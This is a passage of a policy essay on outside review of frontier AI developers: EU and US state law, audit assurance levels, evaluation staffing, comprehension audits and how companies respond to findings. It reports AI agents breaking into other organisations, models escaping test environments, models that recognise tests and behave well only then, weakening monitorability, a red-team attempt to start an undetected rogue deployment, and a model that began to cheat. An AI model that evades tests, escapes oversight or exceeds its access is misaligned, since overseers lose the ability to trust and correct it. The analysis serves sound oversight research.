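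Outside scientists can help start an investigation. According to the European Commission, a panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete risk. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (SpringLex, 2025) requires a simple majority of the members to approve an alert, so at least 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The alert must give the relevant facts and reasons. The Commission may then use its powers but does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

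These provisions let the Commission carry out a study, but they do not clearly let it make a developer carry one out. Reading "additional information" in Article 91 to include the results of a test nobody has run yet would stretch the words, though a lawyer might argue for it. Article 93 lets the Commission request safeguards, the withdrawal of a model, or steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation and legal representatives. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to test. The Commission could still fine a developer whose tests were inadequate, but the fine would not specify what study the developer should do.

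The difference matters when a study needs more than access to the model. Commission experts with full access could measure how well a model answers virology questions. A study of lonely users would also need usage records, and Article 92 grants access to the model but does not clearly cover its users' messages. Loneliness also may not count as a systemic risk.

The AI Office is also limited by its staffing. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the Commission was adding 38 people to the Office (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). These staff cannot repeat every important test at every developer, so they will have to rely heavily on studies the developers designed.

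So far the office has moved cautiously. It calls informal talks with developers a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when they are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

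OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If it does not, the Commission would lack authority over some of the models that most need investigating.

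The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the Act, goes further on outside testing. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators unless the new model is as safe as one already assessed or they have searched and found nobody suitable. They also agree to do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which is close to the promise Stelling and colleagues could not find in most frameworks. The AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators on expertise and independence, and discussed it with 19 organisations in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Better evaluators will help, but under the code the developer still hires them and can largely decide what to ask them to do.

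### What American states require

California's SB 53 already protects some whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

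Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

These laws impose different duties, though people often discuss them as stronger and weaker versions of the same thing. A developer could comply with all of them without ever studying a danger it preferred not to investigate.

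| Law | Duty to disclose | Outside examination | Power to order the developer to run a particular study |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents and information for the Commission | Evaluations by the Commission or its experts | No clear power |
| California SB 53 | Published framework; incident reports | No required audit | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Published framework; incident reports | No required audit | None |
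| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Published framework; incident reports | Annual audit from 2028 | None |

A law that enforces a company's own framework has the same gaps as the framework. SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million for a violation, but Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as one. A prosecutor would have trouble showing that a company broke a promise to "consider" something. The fine is also small for a large developer. One with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under 11 minutes, while its maximum EU fine would be about $1.5 billion.

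The federal government has even less power to decide which questions are studied. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements that focus largely on national security, as Hatheway points out. The FRONTIER Act, still pending in Congress, would add licensed verifiers.

### Amodei's proposal

In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a federal law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would let the government block risky training, and it might make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

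The power to block training is the most important part for research because it would let officials require specific tests before a training run, something like the FDA's control over sales. But the law would need to specify who chooses the research questions, because otherwise a developer might satisfy a duty to assess risk with another survey of 16 employees.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks accused this plan, too, of "regulatory capture." The phrase usually means that an industry controls its regulator, but here the worry is that big companies will use safety rules to keep out small ones. That worry is reasonable, because if the required assessments cost $2 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice, while a start-up with $20 million would lose a tenth of its revenue. A revenue threshold like New York's would largely solve this problem,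 though it would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

The critics have a stronger argument about who decides what counts as a danger. Companies that help write the rules may prefer questions about catastrophes, which they already study a lot, to questions about the everyday harms of their products. This is a good reason to keep companies from controlling the list of required studies, but it doesn't justify having no list, since companies would then control the whole research agenda.

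### Would officials make things worse?

Officials can choose bad questions. They may order a study because its topic was recently in the news, or one that looks impressive but settles nothing. An appeal can correct officials' mistakes. In 2024 a federal appeals court set aside an EPA order to test a chemical on birds because the agency had not supported the order with enough evidence.

An AI regulator could reduce such mistakes by publishing a draft of each order, with reasons, and giving scientists and the developer 30 days to criticise it. It could also limit itself to a few orders a year, since experts working on a pointless study are unavailable for a useful one.

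Delay is harder to fix. The asthma trials took more than six years from order to decision, and an AI developer would have replaced its model many times in that period. A regulator could instead require every new model above a certain level of ability to go through the same virus study, with 320 novices and a fixed analysis, and bar the developer from releasing the model until the results were in. The regulator would need to update the test as models improved, but it would not have to start a new legal process each time. Delay also matters less when a study is about people rather than models. If heavy use of chatbots makes teenagers more isolated, the release of a new version is unlikely to change that.

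Some studies would create the knowledge they are meant to guard against. If testers retrain an unprotected model to be better at biology and collect its most useful answers, anyone who stole the results would have a better weapon manual than any customer could get. Running such a study could sometimes be more dangerous than leaving the question unanswered.

Regulators can avoid much of this danger by using a harmless stand-in. For example, novices could try to grow a harmless virus that requires the same laboratory skills. Where no safe stand-in exists, a government laboratory might do the work in secret, or officials might decide against it and record why. The developer should be able to warn officials about the danger but should not make the decision, because it also has commercial reasons to prefer that nobody does the study. The objection applies to only a few subjects, since findings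 such as that a chatbot makes people lonelier could not help anyone build a weapon.

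## Limits that better procedures do not remove

If a regulator could order any study, an impartial body chose and paid the reviewers, and the reviewers could publish everything they found, most complaints about independence would disappear. But Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about the state of the science, and better contracts would not resolve those doubts.

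### Access is not evidence

Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* in September 2026, as developers were promising to let outsiders examine their operations. It asks how to make the results useful, and distinguishes access, which is permission to look, from evidence, which is an observation that helps to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. An evaluator might be allowed to read ten million transcripts of a developer's internal agents and still not know which patterns would distinguish a scheming model from a clumsy one.

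METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic illustrates the difference. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic later cut from the report, so the cuts cannot explain why METR remained so unsure how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. The access was still useful. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it examined the evidence.

One limit is that tests of ability become less informative as models improve. If one model solves 49 of 50 tasks and its successor solves all 50, the test cannot show whether the successor is slightly better or ten times better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks, but these take a lot of work to calibrate because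 METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. For a month-long task, either someone has to spend a month on it or METR has to estimate the time.

Tests of ability also have an older weakness. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes, they give only a lower bound on what a model can do. If testers fail to get a model to plan a cyberattack, somebody more skilled may still succeed. A failed attempt is reassuring only if the testers are better than real attackers at finding dangerous uses. That is difficult for a small team with a few weeks, when attackers may have the model for a year.

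Almost no tests exist for some harms, so better procedures have little to improve. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that evaluations mostly measure what text models can do, and neglect how people interact with the models and how the models affect society. Even reviewers with full authority to investigate whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier would first have to work out how to measure that effect.

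### How sure an audit can be

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length | What auditors can use | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to the main systems, samples of logs, records of computing use and decisions, interviews across the company | Expected by mid-2026, given better protection of trade secrets and standard methods |
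| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, more continuous monitoring, authority to examine any concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Not yet feasible |

At the lower two levels, auditors can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4.

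Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet achievable because the technology and working methods are immature. AAL-3 would require, for example, computing records with cryptographic proof of their origin, and a lead auditor who coordinates many subcontractors for years. Brundage and colleagues call for research to make both levels technically possible and affordable, and for early pilots at the leading companies.

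To rule out deception, an auditor has to establish that something does not exist, such as an unrecorded training run on undisclosed computers. Interviews and documents cannot establish that, however cooperative the company is.

Even METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic probably fell short of AAL-2. The interviews and internal data fit that level, but the assessment covered only one question, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Better terms could fix these shortcomings but could not make AAL-4 possible.

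### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to tell testing from real use and adapt its behaviour, for instance by acting more safely during tests. A model that can both deceive people and recognise tests could look harmless until it is released.

Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous. A behaviour test catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 safe ones. Of the 73 models that pass, only one is dangerous, or about 1.4%, so passing is evidence that a model is safe. Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test about four times in five and behave well when they do. The test then catches only about 2 of the 10, and 8 of the 80 models that pass are dangerous, which is 10%, the same share as before the test.

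Nobody knows how often models recognise that they are being tested, and recognising a test is not a sign of bad intentions. Running the same test a thousand more times would not help, because a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again. More realistic tests would help until models learn to recognise those too.

Reviewers have relied on a model's visible reasoning to get around this problem, since a model may write that it thinks it is being tested. Developers also commonly use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how such oversight might change, and warned that its foundations were likely to erode unless somebody intervened.

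By December the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had evidence from its own pre-release tests of models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

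An agreement that gives evaluators every transcript is less useful if the transcripts reveal less about why the model acted. Apollo proposes deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. That access is worth having, but UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### Too few people, too little time

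Published assessments inside or alongside companies have been small. The table converts the labor spent on four of them into person-weeks (one person working full time for a week).

| Assessment | People and time | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| METR on the pace of Anthropic's research | 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | 27.5 |
| Six outsiders on Google DeepMind's safety case | About a day a week each for three months | About 16 |
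| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring | Two people for three weeks | 6 |
| METR on Anthropic's monitoring | One person for three weeks | 3 |

The total is about 52 person-weeks, or one person's work for a year. The smallest of the four had a single tester, who had to imagine being "an evil Claude" and work out how to start a rogue AI deployment without getting caught, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. The tester found several weaknesses in three weeks, so more people would probably have found more.

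More money would pay for more evaluators, but it would not slow the release of new models. On 1 September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, and three weeks later it published another for Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). It had ten business days of access for each. Both summaries came out while METR was still working on its eleven-week assessment. Fitting that assessment's 27.5 person-weeks of work into the three weeks between the summaries would have required about nine full-time people. Even with that many people, some steps could not be sped up, because an evaluator needs to read the documents before knowing what to ask in an interview.

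The longer reviews fall behind model development. METR's verdict on the models that Anthropic had on 15 July appeared 16 weeks later, after METR had summarised its tests of both newer models. A yearly audit is slower still. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that the audit in the Illinois law covers a developer's compliance with the law's requirements. Once a year may be often enough to check whether a company follows its procedures, which change slowly, but it is much too seldom to check a claim about what the latest model can do.

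Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the pace of each check to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, review major changes such as releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily. They would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. This is honest, but a finding about a model with certain tools and filters might lapse the day an engineer connected the model to a new database, and readers could end up with many expired reports.

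AI could do some of the work, and evaluators already use it to read transcripts. So far it seems less able to decide what to look for. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models may improve at this, but reviewers would then be relying on AI to design the tests it is given.

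### Research that its authors may not understand

An evaluator who wants to know why a developer ran a study a certain way usually asks the person responsible, which only works if that person knows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic reported that as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning the model completes most of a task from a general request while a human supervises and approves the result. Someone can approve work without understanding it. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

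Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly. Auditors, preferably outsiders embedded in the company, choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models. They study the code, experiments and records without telling the team. Then they question the people responsible in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like a thesis defence. The team can use AI to find and display its work but not to answer questions.

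At least one person must adequately explain each important part of the design, the code and the process. The auditors look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it, since people can cram before a meeting. They give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands what it couldn't explain. Repeated failures suspend the unit's right to release anything. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

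In the imagined virus study, an AI agent might have chosen the sample size, analysed the protocols and written the conclusion. In a comprehension audit, the scientist who approved the study would have to explain why it used 80 novices and what it could have missed. A scientist who couldn't explain this would fail the audit, even if the study was sound.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen audits it would take to find at least one failure. If teams fail to understand 25% of their work, 17 audits per quarter have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If they fail to understand only 5%, the same 17 audits have about a 58% chance (1 − 0.95^17), and it takes 90 to reach 99%. Missing even a rare failure matters because one badly understood change to training could affect every later model.

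The evidence that understanding is declining is suggestive but not conclusive. Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the projects were producing more code while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. The rate was far lower for accounts that run fleets of AI agents. But comments are a rough measure of attention. If a project's output quadruples and its reviewers write as many comments as before, the rate per line falls by 75% even if they work just as carefully. Some reviewers may also have replaced comments with better automated tests. A company's private code could get more or less human review than an open-source project.

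A randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. Programmers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, with no significant gain in efficiency on average. The study tested learners, and experts may cope better. Still, if people were approving work they had not followed, one would expect both comments and understanding to fall.

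Comprehension audits have two serious limits. First, they need many skilled auditors. If two people spent a week on each of 17 audits, a single company's audits would take 34 person-weeks a quarter, more than METR spent on its whole assessment of Anthropic's research. Second, the proposal does not expect teams to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry generally understands. A team could therefore pass by perfectly explaining its change to the training process, even if neither the team nor the auditors knew why the resulting model had started to cheat.

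### Being right without being able to delay anything

A finding informs people, but preventing a company from proceeding until it has answered the finding requires a power to delay. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but nothing in its agreement allowed it to delay the next model while the two sides argued about it.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* tries to measure how often companies respond to outsiders' findings. The team identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of these, 211 were unfavourable to an identifiable model or developer and could point to a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. The team classed 179 of the 211 as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%),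 it found no specific and proportionate response on the public record, such as a new safeguard that the company attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure shows that the public usually cannot tell whether a warning led to anything. It does not show that companies ignored that share of findings, because a developer may fix a flaw quietly, withdraw the model before fixing it, credit its own staff, or think the finding is wrong. Anthropic fixed one weakness from METR's March visit within a day, but nobody outside could have counted that fix if METR had not reported it. A duty to reply to each serious finding would be a simple way to make companies' responses visible, even without a power to delay.

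Reviewers with the power to delay releases would be much harder to ignore, but with poor measurement they would often delay safe models. In the example of 100 models, the original test flagged 27, of which 18 were safe, so a reviewer who stopped every flagged model would be wrong two times out of three. That error rate may be acceptable if the dangerous models could kill thousands of people and a delay lasts a month. If each delay lasted a year, it would be hard to justify, and the developer would have a good case for ignoring or abolishing the reviewer. Short delays that force the developer to produce better evidence seem more defensible than an outright veto.

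### Confidence that a review has not earned

A favourable review can do harm if people read more into it than the reviewer found. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, METR was careful to limit its scope to whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, or would do so with the new model. METR did not verify that Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies or assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version for Anthropic's system card. A customer who learns only that METR evaluated the model before release could easily conclude that METR had found it safe.

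Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of treating a judgement about one part as a judgement about the whole an abstraction error. An audit can be accurate about what it covered and still lead people to make this error. An auditor may examine a company's flagship model, which behaves well, but not an internal model with wider permissions. Engineers may loosen a filter after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still do damage as part of an agent with access to other software. A company that protects its public product well may also fail to secure its model weights, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved.

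Outside review may also make the developer less careful. A safety team that expects METR to test a model might drop a test of its own, and managers could cite the outside review to overrule an employee who wants more time. If both happened, the company would know less about its model than it would have without the outside review.

The record so far doesn't support the conclusion that weak reviews are worse than none. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained a model, and METR later caught the miscounted answer in the staff survey. Even by the Belfer Center's strict definition, 25 significant findings led to a specific public response.

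These corrections required someone who could read the documents and ask awkward questions. They did not require a test that no model can recognise, AAL-4 or the power to stop a release. Abolishing such reviews because they are incomplete would not make customers more cautious, since developers would keep publishing reassuring reports of their own.
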